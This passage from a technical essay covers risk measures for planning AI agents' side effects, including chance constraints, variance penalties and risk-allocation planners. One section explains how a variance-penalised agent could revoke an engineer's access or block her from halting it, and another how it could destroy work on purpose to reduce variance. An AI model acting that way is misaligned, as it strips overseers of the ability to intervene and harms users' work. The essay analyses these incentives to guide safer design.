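Software agents have a related problem, because two actions together can do more harm than the sum of their separate harms. Deleting a database might take three hours to repair if there is a backup, and deleting the backup might take one hour to repair if the database is intact. Deleting both could take 1,000 hours to repair. This doesn't violate subadditivity, which applies only when the combined harm is the sum of the separate harms. But deposits calculated separately for each deletion would be far too small, so the planner has to measure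 risk on the total harm from the run.

### Why the tail needs the whole run

The average is easier to work with than the probability of exceeding a limit, because the average cost of a run is the sum of the average costs of its steps. Kim and Jang (2026) prove in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* that this probability can't be calculated from the steps separately.

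Suppose each of two steps has a 1/2 chance of wasting an hour, and the limit is one hour in total. The chance of exceeding the limit is 1/4 if the steps are independent and 1/2 if a single hidden fact decides both. With ten such steps and a limit of nine hours, the chance is about 1 in 1,000 if the steps are independent but still 1 in 2 if they are linked. An agent's mistakes are often linked because one wrong belief, such as what a credential can access, affects every step that relies on it.

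A limit on the tail can also give conflicting answers at different points in a run. Suppose the average over the worst two-thirds of outcomes must not exceed 20 hours. The agent's first step leads with equal probability to one of two situations. In one, the final cost is 30, 10 or 10 hours, and in the other it is 40, 0 or 0, with each figure equally likely. The worst two-thirds average 20 hours in either situation, so the plan is certain to be acceptable after the first step. But before that step, the worst two-thirds are 40, 30, 10 and 10, which average 22.5, so the planner rejects the plan. Majumdar and Pavone describe this kind of conflict and recommend applying the measure at each step to the next cost plus the remaining risk. They admit that the resulting number is harder to interpret.

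### A comparison of the rules

Kim and Jang also tested what the different limits cost in practice. Each of their rules picks the strategy with the best estimated outcome from a fixed list of candidates, subject to a budget L:

- The average rule requires the estimated average cost to be at most L.
- The margin rule requires the average plus κ standard deviations to be at most L, where κ is a number the user picks.
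- The chance constraint requires P(C > L) to be at most δ.

With κ at 1, the margin rule would pick B in the storage example, since B's average plus one standard deviation is about 5.4 hours. It would switch to C once κ passed about 2.1. Kim and Jang object that κ doesn't correspond to any stated tolerance for going over budget. The survey *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (2022) adds that the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation fails monotonicity, because the standard deviation treats variation below the mean the same as variation above it.

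Kim and Jang could calculate the true results of every strategy in four of the test problems: a simulation of sepsis treatment, a model of tumour growth, real intensive-care records with simulated outcomes, and the maintenance of jet engines. The costs were treatments, doses or crew-hours, and each problem had 21 to 25 candidate strategies. Kim and Jang added random errors of 15% to the estimated costs and outcomes, set δ at 20%, and repeated each test with ten random seeds.

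In the table below, "outcome lost" is the gap in percentage points between the chosen strategy and the best one whose true average cost fits the budget. "Over budget" is the share of choices whose true average cost exceeds the budget. The figures are averages over a range of budgets.

| Problem | Average rule: outcome lost | Average rule: over budget | Margin rule: outcome lost | Chance constraint: outcome lost | Chance constraint: over budget |
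|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 2.5 | 8.0% | 19.9 | 16.9 | 0.00% |
| Tumour | 0.5 | 15.2% | 18.4 | 11.1 | 0.02% |
| Intensive care | 3.5 | 7.3% | 17.2 | 14.9 | 0.00% |
| Maintenance | 0.4 | 5.3% | 12.3 | 9.5 | 0.21% |

The margin rule never went over budget on this measure. The average rule did, partly because of a selection effect. A planner that picks among strategies whose estimated cost fits the budget tends to let in those whose cost it has underestimated.

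The "over budget" column understates the difference between the rules because it counts only strategies that exceed the budget on average. In the sepsis problem with a budget of 12 treatments, the strategies chosen by the average rule exceeded the budget in 42.7% of simulated runs, compared with 12.6% under the chance constraint. Twelve of the 21 candidates stayed within that budget on average, but five of those twelve exceeded it more than a fifth of the time.

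In the sepsis problem, limiting the risk of overruns lowered simulated survival by about 14 percentage points compared with the average rule. That would be a bad trade if going over budget only meant ordering more supplies.

Kim and Jang also tried a limit on the tail average. With δ at 20%, the selected strategies went over budget in only about 1% to 3% of runs, compared with 6% to 12% under the chance constraint. When they compared the two limits at the same actual overrun rate, the outcomes differed by less than one percentage point in three of the four problems. In the maintenance problem the gap was about five points, nearly all of it from one choice at one budget. The tail average thus gave much the same range of options, but users could no longer tell from δ how often to expect an overrun.

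The chance constraint depends on good cost estimates, although it tolerated moderate errors. In the sepsis problem, the share of chosen strategies that were over budget on average was zero when the estimates were 10% too low, 0.7% when they were 30% too low, and 33% when they were 50% too low. In the intensive-care problem, one fitted model's estimates were only about 5% too low overall, but they ranged from 28% too low to 79% too high across strategies. With that model, 12% to 15% of the chosen strategies were over budget on average.

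A fifth test limited notifications, using data from 349 people in a trial of Drink Less, an app for reducing alcohol use. With a budget of 15 notifications, the chance constraint led to nearly as many uses of the app as the average rule (2.63 versus 2.66) and had a lower estimated chance of going over budget (11.5% versus 14.9%).

The study is only indirect evidence about software agents. Its 20% threshold is far looser than anyone would accept for deleted data. Its costs also build up in small units, so none of the problems includes a single enormous loss like Plan A's. The chance constraint and the tail average differ most when such a loss is possible.

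### When each criterion suits

The average suits anyone who can spread losses over many runs, as an insurer does. A cloud provider that cleaned storage for 100,000 customers and compensated them for lost work should choose Plan B, because it would expect to pay for 100,000 hours of lost work, compared with 600,000 under Plan C. Majumdar and Pavone also accept the average when the distribution is known not to have a long tail.

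A variance penalty makes most sense when costs are spread fairly evenly around their mean and the user wants them to be predictable. Limiting the worst case is appropriate for a few narrow control tasks, but as a general rule it prevents useful work. Majumdar and Pavone point out that a self-driving car whose only goal was never to crash would stay in the garage.

A chance constraint suits events that either happen or don't, such as a collision. It also works when the size of an overrun barely matters. Kim and Jang give the example of a crew-hour budget, where going over by one shift or by three causes the same administrative problem. They recommend the tail average when harm grows with the size of the overrun, as with cumulative exposure to a drug.

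By that reasoning, the tail average is the better choice for an agent that can delete data, but it requires an estimate of how large the rare losses are. If Plan A's disaster turned out to lose 10,000 hours, its tail average would be 5,000 hours rather than 500. A company that can't make such an estimate could instead use several chance constraints, such as at most a 1% chance of losing over 10 hours and at most a 0.01% chance of losing over 100. B fails the 10-hour constraint and A fails the 100-hour one, so C is left, and the company doesn't need to estimate exactly how large A's loss would be.

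## Planning with a penalty on cost variance

A planner can score a few ready-made plans by computing E[C] + λ Var(C) for each. An agent that chooses step by step has too many possible policies to score one at a time, so planners usually use dynamic programming, which finds the best action for the last step, then for the step before it, and so on back to the start. This works for the average cost, which adds up over the steps, but not for variance.

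### Why the best continuation can spoil the whole plan

Suppose an agent has to move a shared file, harm is measured in hours of lost work, and λ is 0.25. Half the time nobody is using the file and moving it does no harm. Otherwise a team is working in it, and the agent can either lock the team out or move the file while they work. Locking them out always causes 7 hours of lost work, while moving the file is equally likely to cause none or 8 hours.

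Once the agent has found the team there, locking them out scores 7 and the live move scores 4 + 0.25 × 16 = 8, so locking looks better. Over the whole run the order reverses:

- A policy of locking costs 0 or 7 hours. The average is 3.5, the variance is 12.25 and the score is about 6.6.
- A policy of moving the file live has an average of 2, a variance of 12 and a score of 5.

The law of total variance explains the reversal. If X is the situation the agent finds after its first step, then

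Var(C) = E[Var(C | X)] + Var(E[C | X])

The first term is the variance remaining within each situation, averaged over the situations. The second is the variance between the situations' average costs. For locking, the first term is 0 and the second is 12.25, because the two situations average 0 and 7 hours. For the live move, the first term is 8 and the second is 4, because the situations average 0 and 4 hours. A planner misses the second term if it considers only what can happen after the agent finds the team.

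An agent that starts with the better policy and replans when it finds the team will therefore switch to locking. *The Variance of Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Sobel, 1982) gives an even simpler counterexample. Two continuations both have zero variance, but when the same first step is added before each, one of the resulting plans has four times the variance of the other.

### Calculating the variance of a run

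For a fixed policy, the variance is easy to calculate. Let v(s) be the average total cost from state s onwards and V(s) its variance. If the cost of a step depends only on the current state and action, Sobel's recursion is

V(s) = θ(s) + γ² × Σ P(s′ | s) V(s′)

Here θ(s) is the variance of γ × v(s′) over the possible next states s′, and γ is the discount on later steps. The two parts are the terms of the law of total variance. The discount is squared because multiplying an amount by γ multiplies its variance by γ².

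Sobel's numerical example uses rewards with a discount factor γ of 0.5. In one state, the agent can take a certain total of 3 or wait. Each step of waiting has a 20% chance of leading to a state worth 20 in total, and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. The average total from waiting satisfies v = 0.5 × (0.2 × 20 + 0.8v), so v is 3.33. The one-step variance θ is 11.1, so the variance of the total satisfies V = 11.1 + 0.25 × 0.8 × V, which gives 13.9. A planner that considers only the average waits for the extra 0.33. With a variance penalty, it takes the certain 3 once λ is above about 0.024.

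Sobel also gives a version for runs with a fixed number of steps. But the recursion only evaluates a policy already chosen. He warns that policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving its action in each state, may never finish on a criterion like this, or may stop at a policy that isn't the best.

Filar, Kallenberg and Lee (1989), in *Variance-Penalized Markov Decision Processes*, penalise the variability of individual rewards. They work with state-action frequencies, the proportions of time the agent spends in each state taking each action. The average reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, but the variability also involves the square of that average, so the search for a policy becomes a nonlinear program.

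For side effects, the variance that matters is that of the run's total cost, because per-step variance may not reflect the risk to the run as a whole. Suppose one agent alternates between steps that cost nothing and steps that cost 2 hours, so ten steps always cost 10 hours. Another agent starts with a belief that is right half the time. Its ten steps all cost nothing if the belief is right and 2 hours each if it is wrong. Both agents average 1 hour a step with a per-step variance of 1, but the variance of the total is 0 for the first and 100 for the second.

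### Searching for a policy

Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, get around the failure of backward planning by guessing the mean. The variance of C is the smallest value that E[(C − y)²] can take, and it takes that value when y is the true mean. So the lowest score is the minimum, over both policies and guesses y, of

E[C + λ (C − y)²]

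With y fixed, this is an ordinary average of a charge that depends on the total cost of the run. The planner adds the cost so far to the state, because the charge for further harm depends on how much the agent has already done, and can then work backwards as usual. The algorithm repeats two steps:

1. Set y to the average cost of the current policy.
2. Find the best policy for that y.

In the file example, if the planner starts with locking, it sets y to 3.5. The charge for locking is then about 10.1 and the average charge for the live move is about 8.1, so the planner switches to the live move. The new y is 2, and the live move still has the lower average charge, so the algorithm stops.

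Xia and Yu prove that the algorithm reaches a local optimum after finitely many rounds, though a quite different policy might do better. They also give a condition that guarantees the best policy overall. In their tests, the algorithm found the best policy for investing and for managing a queue, but only local optima for managing inventory. *Global Algorithms for Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) claims to give the first method that computes globally optimal policies for processes that run indefinitely.

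*Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) gives a reason to expect difficulty in general. It proves that maximising the average reward under a cap on variance is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. A planner able to solve this problem could also decide whether a list of n whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums, for which no fast method is known. In the planning version of the puzzle, the run has a 50% chance of ending at once with a total of zero. Otherwise the agent passes through n steps, and at step i it must either add the i-th number to the total or subtract it. The variance can be zero only if the second kind of run also totals zero, which requires an equal split.

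The proof concerns a cap on variance, but a short calculation extends it to the penalty. If the longer run always costs D, the score is D/2 + λD²/4. When D is an integer and λ is above 2, the score is zero if D is zero and positive otherwise, and randomising doesn't help. Finding the lowest score would therefore also settle the puzzle.

The difficulty depends on how finely the designer measures costs. With 50 steps that can each cost up to $1,000,000, there are about 5 billion possible totals in cents but only 50,001 in units of $1,000. Mannor and Tsitsiklis show that rounding in this way gives answers that can be slightly off in both the average and the variance, and that the computing time depends on how fine the rounding is.

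When the state space is too large even for that, or the probabilities are unknown, the agent can learn from rollouts. Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2012), in *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria*, use a policy gradient, a method that adjusts the policy's numerical parameters a little at a time in the direction that improves the score. Their main algorithms handle a cap on variance and a ratio of reward to standard deviation, and they say other criteria follow immediately. For E[C] + λ Var(C), their formulas lead to this procedure:

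1. Run the current policy several times and record each run's actions and total cost.
2. Estimate the average cost μ.
3. Give each run the charge C + λ (C − μ)².
4. Adjust the parameters to make the actions in runs with low charges more likely and those in runs with high charges less likely.

This also finds only a local optimum. Tamar and colleagues prove convergence and demonstrate the method on a portfolio problem. *Variance Penalized On-Policy and Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (2021) presents a later learning method that also adds the variance penalty to the objective.

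Rare disasters are hard to learn about from rollouts. Most batches of 100 rollouts of storage Plan A contain no loss, so the estimated variance and tail average are both zero. When a batch does contain a loss, the squared term makes the penalty for that run very large and causes an abrupt update. A designer can use more rollouts, or simulate the disaster more often and correct for the oversampling, but the second option requires knowing what the disaster is.

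### What a variance figure says about probability

The person responsible for an agent usually wants to know the chance of a large loss. Cantelli's inequality gives an upper limit on it from the mean μ and variance σ², whatever the shape of the distribution. For L above the mean,

P(C ≥ L) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (L − μ)²)

The proof applies Markov's inequality to (C − μ + t)², where t ≥ 0. This square has mean σ² + t² and is at least (L − μ + t)² whenever C reaches L, so the probability that C reaches L is at most (σ² + t²) / (L − μ + t)². Setting t = σ²/(L − μ) minimizes this bound and gives the formula.

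The table applies this to the three storage plans with L set to 10 hours. It also shows the limit from Markov's inequality, which uses only the average.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit from Cantelli's inequality | 99.5% | 19% | 0% |
| Limit from Markov's inequality | 50% | 10% | 60% |
| True chance | 0.5% | 5% | 0% |

For A and B, adding the variance makes the limit looser. Cantelli's inequality gives a tighter limit than Markov's only when σ² is less than μ × (L − μ), the variance of a cost with the same mean that is always either 0 or L. Costs that are usually zero and occasionally far above L, as the costs of agents' side effects often are, have a larger variance than that. The limits also put A and B in the wrong order. A is ten times less likely than B to exceed 10 hours, but its variance is far higher because its rare loss is so large.

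Cantelli's inequality ties the margin rule's κ, the number of standard deviations added to the mean, to a stated tolerance δ. If κ is set to √((1 − δ)/δ), any plan that passes the rule has at most a δ chance of exceeding L, whatever its distribution. At a δ of 1%, κ is about 9.9, compared with 2.3 for a normal distribution. The rule is then strict enough that only Plan C passes, and a plan averaging 1 hour would need a standard deviation below about 0.9 hours.

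Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, build a learning method on a bound of this form. They limit the worst single step of a run. The software keeps the highest step cost so far in the state and records only increases, so steps costing 2, 5, 3 and 7 become increases of 2, 3, 0 and 2, which add up to the maximum of 7. The method then learns a policy that maximises reward while keeping

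mean + k × variance ≤ w

where w is the limit on the worst step. The stated confidence is 1 − 1/(k²ψ + 1), with ψ the smallest variance that any policy has. This follows from Cantelli's inequality with L set to the mean plus k times the variance.

Zhao and colleagues report high rewards and low rates of violation in simulated robot movement, and say theirs is the first such method to offer a high-probability guarantee without knowing how the system responds to actions. The guarantee weakens as ψ shrinks. For 99% confidence, k must be about 10 if ψ is 1 and about 100 if ψ is 0.01. If some policy always does the same amount of harm, ψ is zero and the formula gives no guarantee. A limit on the worst step also allows a large total, because a hundred steps of 1 hour each would satisfy a limit of 2 hours per step.

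### Rejecting a plan that is never worse

A plan that is equally likely to cost 0 or 10 hours has a mean cost of 5 and a variance of 25, so at λ = 0.5 it scores 5 + 0.5 × 25 = 17.5. A plan that always costs 10 hours scores 10. The planner picks the second plan, although the first never costs more and half the time costs nothing. Majumdar and Pavone give a similar example with λ = 1, where costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are equally likely and the score is 3.75. Raising the cost of 1 to 2 lowers the score to 3.44.

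Over several steps, a variance penalty can lead an agent to cause harm on purpose. Mannor and Tsitsiklis note that a decision maker who has done unexpectedly well early on may seek losses later to keep the variance small. Suppose an agent's first step costs 0 or 10 hours with equal probability, and its second step lets it destroy up to 10 hours of someone's work. At λ = 0.5, the best policy is to destroy 8 hours of work whenever the first step costs 0. Each run then costs 8 or 10 hours in total, and the score is 9.5.

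This happens only if λ is large relative to the costs. Adding a small amount of harm to one outcome lowers the score only when that outcome's cost is more than 1/(2λ) below the mean. If every policy considered has an average cost of at most 1/(2λ), a policy that is never worse than another scores at least as well. In the example, 1/(2λ) is 1 hour and the averages are at least 5 hours, so the condition fails. With the λ of one millionth used earlier for the $1,000,000 database loss, 1/(2λ) is $500,000, far above that agent's average of $100. A designer can check this condition before using the penalty.

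Variance is also the right measure when the goal is consistency. Mannor and Tsitsiklis give the example of a factory process that deposits material on components, which should all come out alike. Variance is less suited to harm, because it also penalizes runs that cause less harm than usual.

That suggests penalising only costs above the mean. The upper semi-deviation does this:

E[C] + c × √E[max(C − μ, 0)²]

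Majumdar and Pavone list the standard semi-deviation as satisfying five of their six axioms, including the one that rules out these choices. This holds only if the weight c is at most 1. With c at 1, the plan that costs 0 or 10 scores about 8.5, so the planner prefers it to the plan that always costs 10. Without the square root, the same plan scores 11.25 even at a weight of 0.5, and the planner again picks the worse plan, the certain cost of 10.

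This limits how cautious the planner can be. Even with c at 1, Plan B scores about 5.2 and Plan C scores 6, so the planner chooses B despite its 5% chance of losing 20 hours.

Penalising only the excess over the fixed limit L avoids this restriction:

E[C] + λ E[max(C − L, 0)²]

More harm in a run never lowers its penalty, so a plan that never does worse than another never gets a worse score, whatever the value of λ. With L at 10 hours, B scores 1 + 5λ and C scores 6, so the planner picks C once λ is above 1. If the state includes the cost so far, the planner can also work backwards without guessing a mean. For side effects, this penalty seems a better default than variance, although choosing λ still doesn't specify an acceptable probability.

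### Lowering variance by controlling people

Other people's choices add to the variance of C, so an agent can lower its score by taking those choices away. Suppose an agent's job causes 6 hours of side effects if nobody steps in, but in half the runs an engineer notices and prevents the harm. C is then either 0 or 6 hours, with a mean of 3 and a variance of 9, and at λ = 0.5 the score is 7.5. If the agent first revokes the engineer's access, C is always 6 and the score falls to 6. The planner therefore revokes her access, even though she only ever reduces harm. A planner that minimises the mean of C would leave her access in place, because revoking it raises the mean from 3 to 6.

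The incentive leads to this behaviour only if the agent can revoke access and its model predicts how doing so would affect cost. A planner choosing among three ways to clean up storage can't revoke access, but an agent with a general command line might be able to.

Both downside-only measures remove the incentive in this case. The semi-deviation score with c = 1 is about 5.1 with the engineer and 6 without her. Another remedy uses the law of total variance, conditioning on what the engineer does. If the planner penalises only the first term, the variance left once what she does is known, the score is 3 with her and 6 without her. But the planner then ignores a real source of risk, since the outcome depends on whether she happens to be watching.

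Neither remedy helps when interruption itself causes harm. Suppose the engineer halts a database migration in one run out of ten. A halted run leaves the migration half finished and takes up 20 hours, while an uninterrupted run takes up 4. Blocking her lowers the average from 5.6 hours to 4 and the chance of exceeding 10 hours from 10% to zero. Blocking her is therefore better by every measure discussed so far, including the chance constraint and the tail average.

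The designer could treat losing her ability to intervene as a side effect with its own penalty, much as attainable utility preservation can penalise an agent for disabling its off switch. The penalty would have to exceed whatever the agent gains by blocking her. Denying the agent permission to change who can stop it is simpler and works under any measure, but somebody has to know what each credential allows, and the founder of PocketOS says he did not know this.

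## Planning with a cap on the probability of exceeding a cost limit

Some space missions already have a chance constraint, P(C > L) ≤ δ, as a requirement. *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) describes how ground operators decided whether to correct the course of the rovers Spirit and Opportunity before they entered the Martian atmosphere. The operators checked whether the probability of a safe landing was above a threshold, which was 91% for Spirit (δ = 9%) and 96% for Opportunity (δ = 4%).

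Those are loose limits. If both landings had only just met their limits, and the outcomes were independent, the chance of losing at least one rover would have been about 13%. Mission planners can accept that risk because each rover lands once. A company that runs an agent thousands of times a day needs a far smaller δ. It also needs software that finds a good plan within the limit, since nobody can check every run by hand.

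### Turning a probability into a safety margin

Suppose a robot drives alongside a wall. Its true position differs from the planned one by an error with a normal (Gaussian) distribution and a standard deviation σ of 0.2 m, and the chance of touching the wall must be at most 1%. The planned path then has to stay at least this far away:

margin = σ × z(δ)

Here z(δ) is the number of standard deviations that a normal error exceeds with probability δ. For δ = 1%, z(δ) is 2.33, so the margin is 0.465 m. A path meets the requirement if and only if it stays at least that far from the wall. The planner can therefore treat the wall as 0.465 m thicker and look for the shortest path as usual, without calculating probabilities.

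A real drive has more than one moment at which the robot could hit the wall. If the planner checks ten positions and allows 1% at each, the chance of a collision somewhere could be as high as 10%. The exact chance depends on how the ten errors are related, and there is no simple formula for it. Boole's inequality avoids the calculation:

P(collision at any step) ≤ P(collision at step 1) + … + P(collision at step 10)

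If the ten allowances add up to 1%, the risk for the whole drive is at most 1%. An equal split gives each step 0.1%, so z is 3.09 and the margin is 0.618 m, about a third wider than before.

The inequality holds however the errors are related, but it can overstate the total risk. If the robot uses each step's full allowance, the true chance of a collision is exactly 1% when no two collisions can happen in the same drive, and about 0.996% when they are independent. If one gust of wind would cause all ten collisions together, the true chance is 0.1%. A software agent's mistakes are often linked like this, so a planner that adds up their risks may be much more cautious than the user asked for.

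### Spending the risk where it helps

An equal split also ignores where the risk is useful. In 2008, Masahiro Ono and Brian Williams introduced risk allocation, in which the planner chooses each step's share of the risk together with the path. Ono, Williams and Blackmore explain it with a racing car in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014). Driving close to the wall shortens the route at a corner but gains nothing on a straight, so a good driver saves the risk for the corner.

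If one of the ten steps above is at a corner, the planner could allow a 0.91% risk there and 0.01% at each of the other nine, which keeps the total at 1%. The margin then falls from 0.618 m to about 0.47 m at the corner and grows to about 0.74 m on the straight, where the extra width adds no time.

The p-Sulu planner, which Ono, Williams and Blackmore built around this idea, takes a list of goals with times and risk limits. One example asks an air taxi to fly from Provincetown to Bedford by way of a scenic area, with at most a 0.0001% chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone. The planner assumes that the vehicle obeys linear equations of motion and that disturbances are Gaussian. It works in three layers:

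1. For a fixed timetable and no obstacles, it optimises the path and the risk shares together. This is a convex problem, in which any local optimum is the best solution overall.
2. To avoid an obstacle, the vehicle has to be beyond at least one of its sides at every step. The planner searches through the possible choices of side, and drops a group of choices when even an optimistic estimate of its cost is worse than the best plan so far.
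3. It searches through the possible timetables in the same way.

In one test, the obstacle was a randomly placed square, the cap was 1%, and the route had ten steps. The table gives averages over 100 placements, with a million simulated runs to measure each failure rate. "Feedback" means the plan allows for steering corrections along the way.

| Method | Failure rate | Cost of route | Planning time |
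|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised shares, with feedback | 0.96% | 0.666 | 54.8 s |
| Optimised shares, no feedback | 0.95% | 0.672 | 25.0 s |
| Equal shares | 0.02% | 0.726 | 0.4 s |
| 100 sampled disturbances | 12.4% | 0.635 | 41.7 s |

The equal split used about a fiftieth of its allowance, presumably because most steps were far from the obstacle. Its routes cost 9% more than the best method's, but it was at least 60 times faster. The sampled method far exceeded the cap, for a reason discussed below.

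The p-Sulu planner also stayed within its caps on larger problems. On three simulated air-taxi flights with a cap of 0.01%, the chance of entering a no-fly zone was below 0.003%. With an older planner that ignored uncertainty, the chance was 23% to 37%, because its routes ran along the edges of the zones. The safer routes had a 12% to 14% higher cost and took 1 to 6.5 minutes to plan.

In another simulation, a cargo spacecraft approached the International Space Station under two caps of 0.5%. The failure rates were 0.24% and 0.29% with p-Sulu, while the older planner failed almost every time. Fuel use depends on the spacecraft's total change in speed, which was 7.32 metres per second under p-Sulu and 7.30 under the older planner, so the safer plan needed almost no extra fuel.

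These simulations drew their disturbances from the same distributions that the planner assumed, so they don't test whether the model is right. The planner also checks positions only at set moments, and one of its simulated paths appeared to cut across an obstacle between two of them. Planning time grew exponentially with the number of obstacles, which would be a serious problem for a coding agent that could have thousands of files to avoid. Files also don't have distances or Gaussian errors, so margins are of little use for them, but the idea of dividing up a risk allowance still applies.

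### Keeping the accumulated cost in the state

An agent that issues commands has a finite set of choices, which suits a Markov decision process. Dynamic programming works one step at a time, but whether the total cost C exceeds the limit L depends on the whole run. Including the cost so far in the state solves this problem, as in the search for a low-variance policy.

Each state then pairs the agent's situation with the total cost so far, such as "migration half finished, 6 hours lost". Costs are never negative, so a total that has passed L stays above it, and the planner can treat all such totals as a single condition, "over the limit". P(C > L) is the probability that a run ever reaches this condition. If the planner assigns a penalty of 1 when a run first exceeds L and 0 at every other step, the average total penalty equals P(C > L). This average is the sum of the average penalties at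 each step, so the standard methods for constrained MDPs work again.

Tracking the total cost so far in each state makes the model larger. With a limit of 10 hours and costs counted in tenths of an hour, there are 101 possible totals up to the limit, so 1,000 situations become 101,000 states, plus those over the limit. Counting costs in larger units makes the model smaller. If the designer rounds every cost up, the rounded total is never below the true one, so a plan that meets the cap with rounded costs also meets it with the true costs.

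Capping average harm instead of average crossings can rule out plans that never cross the limit. In the storage example, the company would have to cap the average of C at 0.1 hours for Markov's inequality to guarantee that P(C ≥ 10) is at most 1%. That cap would rule out all three plans, even Plan C, whose cost never exceeds 6 hours.

Ono, Pavone and colleagues plan with a similar count, the number of steps at which the vehicle is somewhere forbidden. The average of this count is at least the probability of failure, by Boole's inequality, so a cap on the average is safe. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

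1. Set a price λ for each failure and add it to the ordinary cost.
2. Find the policy with the lowest total cost, working backwards from the last step.
3. Calculate that policy's expected number of failures.
4. Raise λ if the number is above δ, lower it if the number is below, and start again.

The user doesn't have to pick this λ, unlike the λ in a variance penalty. The search usually takes 10 to 30 rounds. In a test on a grid with obstacles, policies planned for caps of 10%, 1% and 0.1% failed in 8.05%, 0.81% and 0.06% of 10,000 simulated runs, respectively.

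Ono, Pavone and colleagues also simulated a Mars landing on real terrain. They divided a square 2 km across into one-metre cells, which gives four million states per stage. The lander had three chances to correct its course. The cost was the distance the rover would have to drive after landing to reach its scientific targets.

| Cap on failure | Calculated risk | Expected drive |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.990% | 637.8 m |
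| 0.1% | 0.016% | 644.8 m |
| 0.01% | 0.0094% | 645.5 m |

Making the landing a hundred times safer added less than 8 metres of driving. In 40 further runs with a cap of 0.1%, planning took about three minutes on average.

In the middle row, the risk is less than a sixth of the 0.1% cap. As λ rises, the best scientific target to aim for changes to one with fewer rocks around it, and the risk drops abruptly. No value of λ gives a risk of exactly 0.1%, so the algorithm stops on the side of the drop where the risk is below the cap.

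A search over penalties for failure can miss the best policy that the cap allows. *Vulcan* (Ayton and Williams, 2018) gives an example with three actions, worth 5, 6 and 10, that fail with probabilities of 1%, 2% and 5%. The paper uses a cap that rises with the reward, but the example also works with a fixed cap of 2%. The second action is then the best one allowed, but no penalty makes it score highest. The third action scores highest when the penalty is below 125 per failure, and the first does when it is above 125.

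A fixed penalty is even less reliable. When Ono, Williams and Blackmore gave a planner a penalty of 10 for hitting a randomly placed obstacle, its chance of a collision ranged from 9.6% to 100%, depending on where the obstacle was. With a penalty of 100, the chance ranged from 0.9% to about 12%.

### Passing the risk down a tree of choices

When there are too many states to work backwards through all of them, a planner can instead start from the present situation and build a tree of the agent's possible actions and their possible outcomes. It must then determine how much risk each branch carries.

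Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO*, derive this quantity, the execution risk, for agents that cannot observe their state exactly. When the agent can observe its state, the formula is simpler, and Ayton and Williams give it in this form:

risk(s) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × risk(s′)

Here r(s, a) is the chance that action a immediately exceeds the cost limit, and the sum is over the next states s′ that are still within the limit.

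Suppose the limit is 10 hours and the agent's first command has a 0.2% chance of exceeding it, a 10% chance of using 6 hours, and otherwise uses none. The rest of the plan then has a 5% chance of exceeding the limit if 6 hours have been used and a 0.1% chance if none have. The execution risk is 0.2% + 10% × 5% + 89.8% × 0.1%, or about 0.79%, which satisfies a cap of 1%.

Santana and colleagues' algorithm, RAO*, uses an estimate of the remaining risk that is never too high. If a branch exceeds the cap even by this estimate, no continuation can meet the cap, so the search drops the branch. RAO* finds the best deterministic policy for a fixed number of steps. Santana and colleagues demonstrated it on restoring a power supply and on autonomous science agents. Ayton and Williams object that good estimates are hard to get in an unfamiliar environment, and that without them the search can go through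 every possible policy.

The search is hard because the planner can't evaluate one branch separately from the rest of the policy. In the example above, a 5% risk after losing 6 hours is acceptable only because that situation is rare and the other branch is safe.

Vulcan, the algorithm of Ayton and Williams, removes this dependence with a stricter test that it can apply to each possible run separately. If the steps of a run had immediate failure chances r₁ to rₙ, let S be the chance of surviving them all, (1 − r₁) × … × (1 − rₙ). The run's score is

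(1 − S) / S

A run that fails gets a score of zero. Ayton and Williams prove that the average score over all runs equals the execution risk. If every run scores at most δ, the average is also at most δ, so the policy meets the cap.

Three commands, each with a 0.3% risk, give a combined score of about 0.91%, which is within a 1% cap. A fourth raises the score to 1.21%, so the search deletes the action that led to that score. Vulcan would also delete the 5% command in the earlier example, even though the plan as a whole was within the cap.

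In exchange, Vulcan can use Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible runs and concentrates on the actions that have done best so far. Ayton and Williams report that it ran 50 to 600 times faster than methods that go through every state, and over 10 times faster than heuristic search on large problems. On problems small enough for them to find the best policy, Vulcan's policies were a few per cent worse on average. It planned for a problem with about 35 trillion states in three minutes, but a search that covers so little of the problem can't have checked every run. Ayton and Williams say that a policy from an unfinished search probably respects the cap for the likely outcomes, but the search may have checked unlikely ones only part of the way. This is a significant gap for an agent whose worst harms come from unlikely outcomes.

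In *ConstrainedZero*, Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues (2024) replace much of the simulation with a neural network that estimates how valuable a situation is, which actions are promising, and how likely the run is to fail from there. They train the failure estimate on complete runs, marking every step as a failure if the run failed at any point. During the tree search, the planner combines each action's immediate risk with the network's estimate of the later risk, and considers only actions whose combined risk is below a threshold.

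During the search, the threshold rises when an action's estimated risk is above it and falls otherwise. With a target δ of 1%, each rise is 99 times as large as each fall. The algorithm also makes sure that at least one action always qualifies, so the agent will take an action that looks too dangerous if every action does. Moss and colleagues therefore accept that the agent may miss the target.

In tests, the planner's failure rates were close to or below their targets. On a standard problem in which an agent has to work out where it is and stop at the right place, the planner had a target of 1% and failed in 1 of 100 runs, while a version with a fixed threshold failed in 66. The planner also met a 1% target in a simulation of aircraft collision avoidance, with no failures. In a simulation of storing carbon dioxide underground, with a target of 5%, it failed 5% of the time, compared with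 69% for the fixed threshold. A hundred runs are weak evidence that a planner meets a 1% target, because an agent with a true failure rate of 3% would also fail at most once in about a fifth of such tests.

### Planning from samples

The margin method needs Gaussian errors, and the tree methods need a list of actions. A planner with neither can still draw samples if it has a simulator. Each sample, or scenario, gives one possible value for every uncertain quantity, such as the wind at each moment of a flight.

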